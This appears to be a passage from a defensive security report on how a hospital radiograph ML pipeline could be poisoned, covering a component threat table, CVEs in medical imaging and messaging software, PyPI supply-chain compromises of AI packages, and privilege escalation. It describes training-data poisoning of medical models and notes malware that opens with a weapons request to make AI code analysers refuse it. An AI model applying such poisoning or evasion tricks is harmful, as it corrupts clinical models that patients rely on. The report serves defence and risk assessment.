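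The examples in *Towards Secure MLOps* don't document the whole path from software compromise to data poisoning. For poisoning, the survey cites a research attack that changes web pages shortly before a crawler collects them, and for privilege escalation, a ChatGPT plugin with excessive permissions. The closest case is an authorised test attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, in which the testers used stolen credentials to move from ordinary to administrator rights. They corrupted the model's outputs and copied training data, but the survey does not mention that they changed it.

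### A threat table for the radiograph network

The next table applies per-element analysis to the radiograph network. Its entries are inferred from how the Boston and Vanderbilt pipelines work, not from real break-ins. "Who can write to it" includes anyone who can change the component's code or settings, as well as its data.

| Component | Who can write to it | What it can change | Main threat | Evidence of a compromise |
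|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integration engine | Interface team, software vendor | Report text; which records reach research | Tampering, spoofing | Text or message counts that differ from the source system |
| Research archive | Copying job's service account, administrators | Pixels, headers, whole studies | Tampering | Images that differ from those in the clinical PACS |
| De-identification program | Research IT staff, library maintainers | Pixels, dates, the numbers linking images to reports | Tampering, disclosure | Black boxes where the original has no text; mismatched records |
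| Converter | Data engineers, library maintainers | Pixels in training images, and perhaps in live ones | Tampering | Different output from a clean copy of the program |
| Label extractor | Data engineers; the cloud provider if a language model reads the reports | Every diagnosis in the label table | Tampering | Labels that disagree with the reports; an unexplained change to a rule or prompt |
| Split script | Data engineers | Which records the model trains on and which test it | Tampering | One patient in both sets; a sudden change in the mix of clinics |
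| Training-set storage | Pipeline service accounts, cloud administrators | Anything in the finished dataset | Tampering, repudiation | Files that changed after the run ended |
| Orchestrator | Platform administrators, anyone who can edit a pipeline definition | The code, settings and order of every step | Elevation of privilege | Unscheduled runs; edited definitions; gaps in the logs |

A real table should name individual accounts, because job titles can hide overlaps. If the converter and the label extractor run under the same service account, an intruder who controls one can probably act as the other. The drawing then shows a boundary that the system doesn't enforce, and the analyst should treat the two as one component until the hospital gives them separate accounts.

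Most of the evidence in the last column comes from comparing a component's output with something outside it, because an intruder could have falsified the component's own logs. Differences need careful interpretation, since a routine software update can change a converter's output and a new clinic can change the mix of patients.

The hospital must still decide which rows to address first. The orchestrator is a strong candidate because it can reach every other step. The label extractor is another because rare diseases are very vulnerable to label flipping.

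## Weaknesses in medical image and message software

Several programs in the threat table open files and messages from other systems. The research archive accepts scans from many machines and perhaps from outside clinics, and the integration engine accepts messages from laboratories, wards and other vendors' products. Opening a medical image safely is difficult because the program has to act on the width, height, compression method and position of each part given in the header before it can verify them. If it relies on a false value, whoever made the file may be able to crash the program, read its memory or take control of it.

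An attacker who takes control of a program also gains its permissions. An image archive needs permission to store scans and often to replace them, and an integration engine usually holds passwords for the systems it connects, so control of either would help an attacker poison data.

Most publicly known flaws have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and a severity score from 0 to 10. The score only estimates how much harm a flaw could do, so a flaw that scores 9.8 may never have hurt anyone. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

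### Memory corruption in Orthanc

Orthanc is a free DICOM server for hospitals and researchers, and the radiograph network could well use it as its research archive. CERT/CC's *Multiple Heap Buffer Overflows in Orthanc DICOM Server* (2026), a notice from a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes nine flaws that the security company Machine Spirits found. Three let an attacker use up the server's memory, and three make the server read memory outside the data it is decoding. The three most serious flaws are heap buffer overflows.

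The heap is an area of memory that a program draws on as it runs. Before decoding an image, the program reserves a block of the heap, called a buffer, to hold the pixels. If it writes more than the buffer can hold, the excess data overwrites adjacent memory, an error known as memory corruption.

The flaw in Orthanc came from the multiplication the server used to calculate image sizes. It used 32-bit numbers, which go up to 4,294,967,295 and then start again from zero. The error is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, which start again after 255. An image 20 pixels wide and 13 high, with one byte per pixel, needs 20 × 13 = 260 bytes, but 8-bit arithmetic gives 260 − 256 = 4. The program reserves 4 bytes and writes 260, so 256 bytes land outside the buffer.

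Orthanc had this bug in its code for reading PAM, a simple image format that a DICOM file can contain. With palette-colour images, in which each pixel is an index into a table of colours, the wrong product let a file pass a check that should have rejected it. The remaining overflow came from the width and height fields. DICOM uses 16-bit numbers for both, so their product always fits in 32 bits, but Orthanc also accepted 32-bit numbers, whose product could overflow.

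To exploit an overflow, an attacker has to get a crafted file to the server and have the server decode it. *CVE-2026-5442* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives one of the three overflows a severity score of 9.8. SecurityWeek's *Orthanc DICOM Vulnerabilities Lead to Crashes, RCE* presents remote code execution, in which an attacker runs their own code on the server over the network, as a direct result of the flaws. CERT/CC writes more cautiously that the overflows can crash the server and may allow code execution "under certain conditions". CERT/CC's wording is easier to defend, because to do more than crash the server, an attacker has to control what the surplus bytes overwrite.

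CERT/CC reports no attacks and lists 1.12.11 as the fixed version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10528* (2026) describes a later overflow that also affects 1.12.11. An exploit for it is public, but the attacker must already have access to the machine. The later overflow has a severity score of 3.3, compared with 9.8 for the earlier flaw on the same scale.

An attacker who could run code on the server could use its permissions to change pixels, headers or whole studies. The memory-reading flaws are much more limited. Two of them can leak fragments of memory, including parts of other DICOM files, into the images that Orthanc produces. This could corrupt some training images and put patient data back into them, but the attacker would have little control over the result. CERT/CC also warns that Orthanc may store a malicious file and trigger the flaw again during later processing, so restarting the server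 may not end the problem.

### Path traversal in pydicom and DCMTK

A path traversal flaw lets a file name direct a program outside its intended folder. When a hospital exports studies to a disc, it includes an index called a DICOMDIR, which lists the location of each image. pydicom, the library used to create the JPG version of the Boston dataset, can read this index and manage the listed files as a set. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32711* (2026), pydicom checked that each listed file existed but not that it was inside the set's own folder. A malicious index could therefore point to a file elsewhere on the computer. If a program then copied or rewrote the set, pydicom could copy that outside file and, in some cases, move or delete it.

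The severity score of 7.8 is for an attack in which the malicious index is already on the computer and a user acts on it. In a hospital, that user might be a technician importing a disc from another clinic, or a script that imports discs automatically. A converter that opens images one at a time, without the index, would not run the faulty code.

The sources differ slightly on which versions are fixed. OSV's *CVE-2026-32711* (2026), a copy of the official record in an open vulnerability database, lists versions 2.0.0-rc.1 to 3.0.1 as affected and only 3.0.2 as fixed. GitLab also lists 2.4.5, which falls inside that range, as fixed. GitLab is probably right, because developers often issue a separate fix for people who can't move to a new major version. Neither record mentions exploitation.

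On its own, this flaw only lets an attacker copy, move or delete existing files whose paths they know or can guess. They can't use it to write a new image or label. Deleting files could still bias a dataset, particularly for a rare finding. The flaw also gives no extra permissions, so an import account that can't write to the training folder can't delete anything from it.

A similar flaw in DCMTK, a DICOM toolkit found in many imaging products, gives an attacker more control. *OFFIS DCMTK* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that when a DCMTK program downloaded studies in a mode that preserves each file bit for bit, it built the file's path from an identifier sent by the server without cleaning it first. A hostile server could therefore make the program write a file outside the chosen folder or empty an existing one, if the program had permission to write there and the destination folder already existed.

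In the radiograph network, an intruder who controlled the research archive might use this flaw to reach the machine that runs the converter. A firewall that blocks incoming connections wouldn't stop this, because the converter starts the connection.

The HIPAA Journal's *Security Researcher Identifies Quintet of Bugs in Toolkit Used in DICOM* (2026) lists versions before 3.7.0 as affected, but MITRE's *OFFIS DCMTK Toolkit Path Traversal* (2026), the official record, also includes 3.7.0. A hospital running 3.7.0 should assume it is vulnerable. When Agarwal published the flaw on 30 June 2026, the fix was in the development code but not in a numbered release. As of 1 July 2026, CISA knew of no exploitation.

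The HIPAA Journal reports that Agarwal found this flaw and four others in DCMTK with ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, then confirmed the flaws by hand. Attackers can buy the same subscriptions to look for flaws.

### Unsafe deserialization in MONAI

Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object as well as the object's values, and those instructions can call other functions. Anyone who loads a malicious pickle file therefore runs the attacker's code. This weakness is called unsafe deserialization. Unlike with an overflow, the attacker doesn't have to guess how memory is laid out.

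MONAI, an open-source toolkit for AI in medical imaging, had this weakness in two places. GitLab's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) describes a function in the data utilities that automatically unpickled, without security checks, any dictionary entry whose name had a certain ending. An attacker would need to get such an entry into data that a MONAI program processes.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) concerns checkpoints, the files that store a partly or fully trained model. One part of MONAI loaded them in a restricted mode meant to load only the model's numbers, but other parts used an insecure method. The attacker has to get the hospital to load a malicious checkpoint, which isn't a demanding condition because teams routinely download trained models from public platforms to save time and money. Both flaws score 8.8.

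GitLab updated its two advisories on 26 September 2025 to name 1.5.1 as the version that fixes these flaws, with a link to the code change. OSV's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025) and *CVE-2025-58756* (2025) both state that no fixed version was known "as of time of publication", 8 September 2025. This official text is out of date, and a hospital that relies on it may conclude that no fix exists. A team on 1.5.0 or earlier should upgrade.

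In MITRE's *CVE-2025-58756* (2025), CISA's assessment of the checkpoint flaw from 9 September 2025 lists no exploitation.

Malicious code in MONAI would run with the permissions of the job that loaded it. A training job can read the whole training set, and if it can also write to storage, the code could change any image or label there. With read-only access, the code could still alter images and labels in memory before the model learned from them, leaving the stored files unchanged. No advisory describes such an attack, but code running inside the training job would be able to carry it out.

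Attackers have already exploited a flaw in MONAI Label, a companion program that radiologists use to mark up images for training. *MONAI Label CVE-2026-133968* (Jack, 2026) reports that anyone who can reach the server can write files anywhere on it without logging in, and that the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw affects all versions up to 0.8.5, and Jack recommends 0.8.8. The listing does not mean that anyone has altered labels. But annotation servers often hold the only copy of labels that experts drew by hand, so if labels were altered, the hospital might have nothing to compare them with.

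### Remote code execution in Mirth Connect

Mirth Connect is an open-source integration engine that carries DICOM images and HL7 messages. HL7 is a family of standards for exchanging clinical information such as test results and radiology reports. Mirth Connect also handles FHIR, a newer HL7 standard designed for web services.

CVE-2023-43208 is another case of unsafe deserialization, in Java. CyberMaterial traces it to the insecure use of XStream, a library that rebuilds objects from XML, a text format for structured data. Patch Day Alert's *The most dangerous server in the hospital* reports that an earlier patch used a denylist, which blocks known dangerous inputs, and that a researcher found a way around it. A list of permitted inputs is usually harder to bypass because it also blocks inputs the developers didn't think of.

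An attacker can exploit the Mirth Connect flaw without logging in and only needs to reach the server over a network. The official record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2023-43208* (2023), and CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* (2024) both describe the flaw as unauthenticated, although some press reports say that an attacker needs to log in.

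Mirth Connect 4.4.1 fixed the flaw in October 2023. The HIPAA Journal's *Critical NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect Vulnerability Under Active Exploitation* (2024) reports that in April 2024 Microsoft described a Chinese group, Storm-1175, using the flaw to break into networks. When CISA added it to its catalogue on 20 May, seven months after the fix was released, many healthcare organisations had still not installed the fix. GCVE also records the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs decoy servers, was still seeing attempts to exploit it on 23 October 2026.

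Keeping the engine off the internet helps but isn't enough, because an intruder already inside the hospital's network can use the same flaw to move between systems. A hospital may also have Mirth Connect without knowing it. In a November bulletin, Medtronic (2023) told customers that its Vital Sync product used Mirth Connect to communicate with another manufacturer's devices. A software bill of materials, which lists a product's components, would reveal this.

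An intruder who controlled Mirth Connect in the radiograph network could rewrite reports on their way to the research archive. Changing "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" in the text would change the label without access to the image or the label extractor. The intruder could also drop messages to keep certain patients out of the dataset. The radiologist's reporting system would still have the original report for comparison.

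### Newer advisories

In September 2026, The HIPAA Journal's *High Severity Vulnerabilities Identified in NextGen Healthcare Mirth Connect* described three more flaws in the engine, all found by Agarwal. One, which requires a login, unlike the 2023 flaw, lets a user run arbitrary database commands, which could reveal stored passwords for connected systems and allow the user to write files. The other two let an attacker use XML to make the server open its own local files and send their contents to the attacker. CISA's *ICSMA-26-253-01* lists no known exploitation as of 10 September.

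HAPI FHIR, a Java implementation of FHIR, had similar weaknesses. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-34361* describes a flaw in HAPI FHIR's validation service that lets an attacker steal access tokens used to log in to legitimate FHIR servers. The service compared only the beginning of each web address, so an attacker could register a domain that began like a trusted one. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55471* (2026) describes a later XML-handling flaw that can disclose local files.

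A flaw in IntelePACS, a commercial picture archive, led the US Food and Drug Administration to issue a Class 2 recall, the middle of its three levels. *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (Yesil, 2026) reports that an attacker could hijack an administrator's session, then modify or delete study data. If the network used this archive, the attacker could change the clinical originals as well as the research copies.

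The most active attacks have been on OpenEMR, a free electronic health record system that an estimated 100,000 medical providers use. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 100 OpenEMR vulnerabilities became public in November 2026 and that attackers began exploiting some of them within 24 hours. The evidence comes from decoy servers run by the security company VulnCheck, where attackers stole database passwords and installed web shells, small programs that let them send commands to a server through a web page. ThreatRoundup's *OpenEMR Attacked a Day After Disclosure* (2026) counts more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses between 9 and 27 November.

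| Software | What an attacker could do | Fixed version | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirth Connect, September 2026 | Run database commands and write files with a login; read files without one | 4.7.2 | None as of 10 September |
| HAPI FHIR | Steal access tokens; read files | 6.9.4 for the tokens, 6.9.10 for the files | None in the records |
| IntelePACS | Change or delete studies as an administrator | In development in November 2026 | None in Yesil's report |
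| OpenEMR | Steal database passwords; read and write files | 8.5.0 | Yes, on decoy servers |

These versions may soon be out of date. JVN (2026), a notice from Japan's public vulnerability database, lists a CISA advisory of 15 October 2026 on dcm4che, another DICOM toolkit. A later JVN notice lists new CISA advisories of 1 December on Mirth Connect and DCMTK, so a team that updated either program in the autumn should check it again.

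Flaws can also lie in the software that medical programs run on. UA.News' *US hospitals update Java over critical vulnerability* reports that US hospitals were searching their networks and medical devices for a critical memory-corruption flaw in Java. The American Hospital Association knew of no harm to hospitals from the flaw.

### Crashes, leaks and controlled edits

Most of these flaws probably wouldn't let an attacker edit a training set. The 2026 advisories discussed above cover nine flaws in Orthanc, the five that Agarwal reported in DCMTK and the three from September in Mirth Connect. CISA's *ICSMA-26-083-01* (2026) adds one in GDCM, another DICOM library, where a crafted file can only stop the program from working. Of these 18 flaws, 13 mainly let an attacker crash a program, exhaust its memory or read data. The other five could plausibly lead to code execution or unauthorised file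 writes, but three of those five are in Orthanc, where code execution is uncertain.

A crash is also a poor way to poison data. It doesn't change existing records, and somebody usually notices it. If a DICOM receiver stays down for an afternoon, some scans may never reach the archive, but the attacker can't easily choose which diagnoses go missing.

The count is a less reassuring guide to what attackers do, because they can pick the flaws that give them control. The 2023 Mirth Connect flaw, which allows code execution, and the MONAI Label flaw, which allows file writes, are both in CISA's catalogue. ThreatRoundup reports VulnCheck figures for OpenEMR in which one SQL injection flaw accounts for 594 attacks, more than half of the total. This flaw lets an attacker send their own commands to the database. Most of the June flaws in DCMTK caused crashes or memory leaks, but it had a more serious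 problem in April. *Bug#1133001* (Bonaccorso, 2026) records a flaw in its image receiver that could let a remote attacker run operating-system commands.

Leaked credentials can also let an attacker change records. A program that presents a stolen FHIR token looks like the token's owner, so if the owner may update records, the thief can do so without exploiting anything else. The same applies to database passwords from OpenEMR and to the credentials stored in Mirth Connect. An attacker with valid credentials can use the system's ordinary editing functions, which makes careful, selective changes easier than corrupting memory does.

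To poison a model, an intruder who controls one of these programs must still find the right records and change them in a way that survives the later steps. A sandbox around the program may keep those records out of reach. The real attacks on Mirth Connect and the decoy OpenEMR servers appear to have had more familiar aims, such as ransomware, password theft and lasting access. None of the reports describes anyone altering medical training data. The evidence therefore supports treating these programs as realistic ways into a pipeline, but poisoning through them remains an inference.

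A hospital deciding what to patch first should consider what each flaw allows and which data the program handles, as well as the flaw's score. A file-write flaw on the server that holds the labels deserves attention before a higher-scoring flaw that can only crash an image viewer. CISA's catalogue is useful for this but incomplete. According to Starks, it contained no OpenEMR flaws on 30 November, three weeks after the attacks on the decoys began.

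## Malicious packages, viewers and devices

An attacker can also enter a pipeline without exploiting a flaw, by hiding malicious code in something the team chooses to install. A short script that converts radiographs may require dozens of packages, because each package it uses depends on others. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository where anyone can publish.

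Many attackers upload fake packages with names that resemble popular ones. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more dangerous method, in which attackers add malware to a genuine, widely used package and publish it under the package's real name, often with credentials stolen from its developers. The malware then steals credentials from whoever installs it. Some of those people publish packages of their own, which become the next targets.

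### When a malicious package runs

Some packages run a script during installation, so malware in that script runs when someone installs the package. Malware can also sit in code that runs when a program imports the package. Python also reads certain files every time it starts. If a package adds a malicious start-up file, the malware runs with every Python program in that environment, including programs that never use the package.

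Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) that "installing a package is an act of trust" because the code has usually run before anyone checks it.

The trigger affects which permissions the malware gains. If the radiograph network's label extractor imports a malicious package, malware that runs on import gets the permissions of the label extractor's service account. Malware in a start-up file also gets the permissions of the converter and the split script if they share the same Python installation, even if the hospital has given each program its own account.

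### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The best-documented series of attacks began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner from Aqua Security that looks for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically when they build their software. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the break-in to late February 2026, when attackers stole a privileged token from Trivy's automated build system on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones kept working. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the attackers could have used an old token that still worked to copy the new credentials.

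On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner, 0.69.4. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for trivy-action, a component that runs the scanner inside other projects' builds. Projects that specified a trusted older version by its label therefore received the malicious code. The malware stole credentials before the real scan ran, so users still saw normal results. The Trivy team identified the attack after about three hours. According to Aqua Security, the malicious scanner was available for about 3 hours 20 minutes and the altered component for about 12 hours. The attackers regained access and published two more malicious versions on 22 March.

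LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many language models, was one of the projects that used Trivy. A label extractor that sends radiology reports to a language model might well depend on LiteLLM. According to PyPI, the Trivy compromise exposed a publishing token, and malicious LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on 24 March. Security researchers attributed the attacks on both projects to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

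Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that the malware in LiteLLM 1.82.7 ran when a program imported certain parts of the package, while the malware in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. PyPI describes the malware as running on installation, which is nearly true of 1.82.8 because the next Python program to start would run it. The malware collected server keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. It also installed a backdoor and tried to spread to other machines in the same cluster.

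Accounts of how long the two versions were available differ widely. LiteLLM (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's *CC-4761* (2026) gives times almost three hours apart. LiteLLM also says the packages were deleted by 16:00 UTC, more than five hours after the first upload, which may explain the longest estimates. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine is the best to use, because PyPI controlled the downloads.

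In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were set to fetch the latest version. A pipeline that fetched it once a day, at a random time, would have had about a one in ten chance of installing the malware, and one that fetched it every hour would almost certainly have installed it. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, LiteLLM's own Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, was not affected because it pinned its dependencies to exact versions.

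The malware was discovered partly because it contained a bug. Trend Micro (2026) describes how the bug started new processes in an endless loop until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, investigated the problem on his computer and raised the alarm. The attackers may have tried to suppress the warning. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the project owner's account closed the public discussion on GitHub, while hundreds of bots filled it with spam.

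### Xinference and Lightning

In April attackers hijacked two more AI packages. One was Xinference, which runs language, speech and other models on an organisation's own servers and could suit a hospital that doesn't want to send reports to a cloud service. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-3000* (2026), somebody submitted a malicious code change that copied secrets from the project's build machine, and three malicious releases (2.6.0 to 2.6.2) followed.

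OX Security (2026) dates the malicious code to 04:08 UTC on 22 April. Gurucul's *Xinference PyPI Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that the maintainers withdrew all three versions later that day, after a user noticed unusual server activity during installation. Satou (2026) found in *TeamPCP strikes again* that the malware ran on import, collected credentials and sent them to the attacker. It did not destroy anything or install anything that would remain after the package was removed. The code contained TeamPCP's name, but the group denied involvement and blamed a copycat.

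The attack on PyTorch Lightning came on 30 April. Lightning handles much of the routine code for training a model, and Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) notes that teams building image classifiers often depend on it. The chest-radiograph project could easily depend on it too. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reports that version 2.6.3 was published 13 minutes after 2.6.2 and carried the same malware. The malware ran on import and looked for cloud credentials and GitHub tokens.

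The malware could also use stolen GitHub tokens to change the victim's code repositories. This capability is closer to data poisoning, because those repositories might include a hospital's label-extraction script. But this function was meant to spread the malware, and the analyses don't describe changes to anyone's data-processing rules.

The security company Socket flagged both versions 18 minutes after upload, according to Hopper (2026), and PyPI quarantined them within hours. *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* (Costa, 2026) describes signs that the releases had bypassed the project's normal process. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, and the attacker had built them with a different version of Python. When an outside researcher posted a warning on the project's GitHub page, one of the project's own accounts closed it within about a minute.

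OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) lists the affected package as "pytorch-lightning", an older package that is still available separately, but Costa found that the attacker published malicious versions only of "lightning". A hospital checking its systems for this incident could therefore miss the malicious versions if it searches only for the name OSV lists.

### Later attacks in 2026

Also in April, attackers published a malicious version of elementary-data, a package that monitors data and machine learning systems for anomalies. According to Techzine's *Malicious Python package poses new supply chain threat* (2026), this version was available for about 12 hours and searched for the passwords to data warehouses, the large databases that organisations use for analysis. A monitoring package needs access to the data it checks, so a stolen password could give attackers direct access to a dataset.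 LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) describes a wave of attacks in May whose targets included the Python package for Mistral AI's language models.

The case closest to medical data came in June, when attackers replaced six packages for genomics, graph machine learning and patient phenotyping (describing a patient's symptoms and traits in a standard form) (Raj, 2026). SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud ‘Hades’ variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons at the start of the malware, probably meant to make AI tools refuse to analyse the code. The malware also seems to include a threat to wipe the user's data if it finds an invalid GitHub token, according to OSV's *MAL-2026-5322* (2026), so clean-up needs care.

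LiteLLM suffered a second attack on 21 October, although the project had moved to signed releases and tighter publishing rules since March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* explains that the attackers used stolen developer tokens to make the release system build from a repository with almost the same name as the real one, which gave the malicious package a valid signature. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) traces the attack to a key that the project had accidentally published in May and never revoked. The release had about 49,000 downloads. It contained a credential stealer and tools for running further code remotely, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

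On 17 November attackers published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates that these versions were downloaded only about 150 times, because PyPI removed the first after 31 minutes and the second after about eight.

| Software | Date in 2026 | When the malware ran | How long it was available |
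|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March | When the scanner ran | About 3 hours 20 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | On import; at Python start-up | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| Xinference 2.6.0 to 2.6.2 | 22 April | On import | Less than a day |
| Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 30 April | On import | Hours at most |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | At Python start-up | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI |
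| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 17 November | At Python start-up | 31 minutes and about 8 minutes |

These times apply only to new downloads. When PyPI quarantines a package, copies already on people's machines stay there until somebody removes them.

### From stolen credentials to altered records

The malware in all these packages stole credentials, and none of the reports describes anyone altering training data. Poisoning by this route is an inference, but it's easy to see how it could happen. If the radiograph network's label extractor imported a malicious package, the malware could copy the key that the extractor uses to write to storage. The attacker would then need to take several more steps:

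1. **Find the key among everyone else's.** The security company Hudson Rock linked an archive from the March LiteLLM theft to 2,488 corporate domains. Somebody would have to notice that one key opened a hospital's training data.
2. **Use it before it stops working.** After the October attack, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours. Replacing stored keys may not lock them out, because the agent-framework malware also tried to request new tokens from cloud services.
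3. **Have permission to write.** A read-only key lets a thief copy the radiographs but not change them. The hospital's storage may also refuse connections from outside its network.
4. **Choose what to change.** The label table is the easiest target, but the attacker would still have to work out which columns and patients matter.
5. **Make the change last until training.** If the pipeline rebuilds the label table from the original reports before each training run, it will overwrite the edit.

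Real thieves have already sorted and tested stolen keys, so they could readily carry out the first two steps. There is no comparable evidence for the other three, which depend heavily on how the hospital has set up its storage.

An attacker could also put the poisoning code in the package itself, without needing a stolen key. The code could alter images in memory during training, as could code run by a malicious MONAI checkpoint. It would have to identify its target to avoid damaging thousands of unrelated projects and drawing attention. Malware can already be targeted to some extent. Researchers at the security company Aikido reported that TeamPCP had also deployed a program that wiped machines if they were located in Iran. Identifying one hospital's dataset would be harder, but an intruder with the remote tools in the October LiteLLM release could search for it manually.

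### Fake viewers and images that contain programs

Hospitals and patients also install programs to view medical images. In February 2025 the security company Forescout reported 29 malware samples disguised as Philips DICOM viewers. They installed a cryptocurrency miner, a keylogger that records what the user types, and ValleyRAT, which gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Forescout attributed the samples to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group. This attack differed from the LiteLLM one because the attackers used the name of a Philips product without breaking into Philips's release process.

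Forescout thought that patients were the more likely targets, since they often use such viewers to see their own scans. The danger to a training set would be greater if a radiologist who labels images installed the malicious viewer. The keylogger could capture the radiologist's password, and the attacker could then use it to change labels through the ordinary annotation program. Forescout didn't report any such tampering, and the cryptocurrency miner suggests that the attackers at least partly wanted money.

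A DICOM image file can contain a program. Every DICOM file begins with a 128-byte preamble, and the standard does not restrict its contents, so that other kinds of software can read the same file. In 2019 Markel Picado Ortiz, a researcher at the security company Cylera, showed that a single file could be both a valid scan and a working Windows program. A normal viewer displays the scan without running the program, so an attacker needs another way to run it.

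This was a demonstration, and it is more relevant to hiding malware in an archive than to poisoning. A converter that extracts only the pixels leaves the malware behind, so the malware wouldn't reach the JPG training set. But the original file would still be in the research archive, where antivirus software might delete it along with the patient's scan.

### The Contec patient monitor

The Contec CMS8000 is a bedside monitor that shows vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. On 30 January 2025, CISA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that its built-in software contained an internet address belonging to a university with no apparent connection to the device. The monitor could fetch files from that address and overwrite its own software with them. It also sent unencrypted patient data to a fixed outside address. The FDA knew of no injuries or security incidents related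 to the problem.

CISA called the file-copying function a software backdoor. It thought the function was very unlikely to be an ordinary update mechanism, because it didn't check the files' integrity or keep track of versions. Team82, the research group at the security company Claroty, disagreed. It found the address in the manual's instructions for connecting the monitor to a central monitoring station, and concluded that the cause was probably careless design.

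Team82's explanation seems more likely, since a manufacturer has little reason to print the address of a secret backdoor in its manual. But both groups considered the monitor dangerous, and a hospital gains little from knowing whether the backdoor was intentional, because anyone who controlled the computer at that address might be able to replace the monitor's software.

A false heart rate from a compromised monitor would be particularly hard to check because, unlike a radiograph altered in the research archive, it has no clean original. It would go into the patient's record and from there into any model trained on vital signs, such as the survival predictors in the MIMIC-III experiments. Only a nurse's separate measurement or a reading from another device could reveal the error. This is also inferred, as neither agency reported altered readings.

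### Why criminals have preferred theft

Integrity360 describes TeamPCP as financially motivated and reports that it worked with the extortion group LAPSUS$. The malware fits that description, since the Trivy, LiteLLM and xinference versions all searched for cryptocurrency wallets. After the March attack on LiteLLM, Brett Leatherman of the FBI predicted more intrusions and extortion attempts. In October, the thieves checked which AI models each stolen Amazon account could use. The security company Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services at the victim's expense.

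Credential theft is profitable because the same malware works on almost any victim, and the thief can use or sell the credentials within hours. Poisoning a medical model requires knowledge of a particular hospital's data, and the attacker may wait months for the model to reach patients. Poisoning is also hard to make money from, because an extortionist has to tell the victim about the damage, and poisoning works only while the victim doesn't know about it.

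An extortionist could get around this by threatening to reveal which records are false. The threat might work even if the attacker had changed nothing, because a hospital without a trustworthy copy of its dataset would struggle to disprove the claim.

Other people might gain from the poisoning itself. A company could want a clinical language model to recommend its drug, as in the experiment by Das and colleagues. A competitor could want a rival's product to fail, and a dishonest clinic could profit from a model that finds too much disease. An employee with a grievance would already have access and know the data. A hostile state might want to damage trust in another country's hospitals, and it could be patient. These motives are plausible, but none of the incidents above provides evidence of them. The program that wiped machines in Iran suggests, though, that a group known for theft will sometimes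 cause damage without profiting from it.

Poisoning is easier to miss than ransomware, whose victims receive a ransom demand, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that no poisoning has happened. People noticed the malicious LiteLLM and xinference versions because computers crashed or behaved oddly, and security companies found other malicious packages by inspecting new releases. An attacker who used a stolen key to log in and change 250 labels would probably cause no crash and leave no malicious package to inspect.

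## Privilege escalation from a first foothold to the dataset

To change 250 labels, an attacker needs write access to the label table, which the first account they compromise usually doesn't have. Suppose a malicious package runs under the account of a data scientist in the chest-radiograph network who can only read the training set. This account gives the attacker a foothold, but they usually need privilege escalation to get write access.

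On a single machine, escalation means going from an ordinary account to root, the Linux administrator account, which can read and change everything on that computer. If the malware is running in a container, which separates a program and its files from others on the same machine, the attacker may also have to escape the container. Cloud permissions offer another route, which may not involve breaking into any machine. An account that can't access the training set may still be able to edit, start or install something in a service that can.

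### Linux servers and containers

The most widely discussed Linux escalation flaw of 2026 is CVE-2026-31431, known as Copy Fail. Microsoft (2026) describes it as a bug in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that lets any user who can run code on a machine become root. It affects nearly every unpatched Linux distribution with a kernel released since 2017. An attacker can't exploit it over a network without first gaining a foothold.

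Containers offer little protection because all containers on a machine share its kernel. Microsoft advises treating the whole machine as possibly compromised if an attacker can run code in any of its containers.

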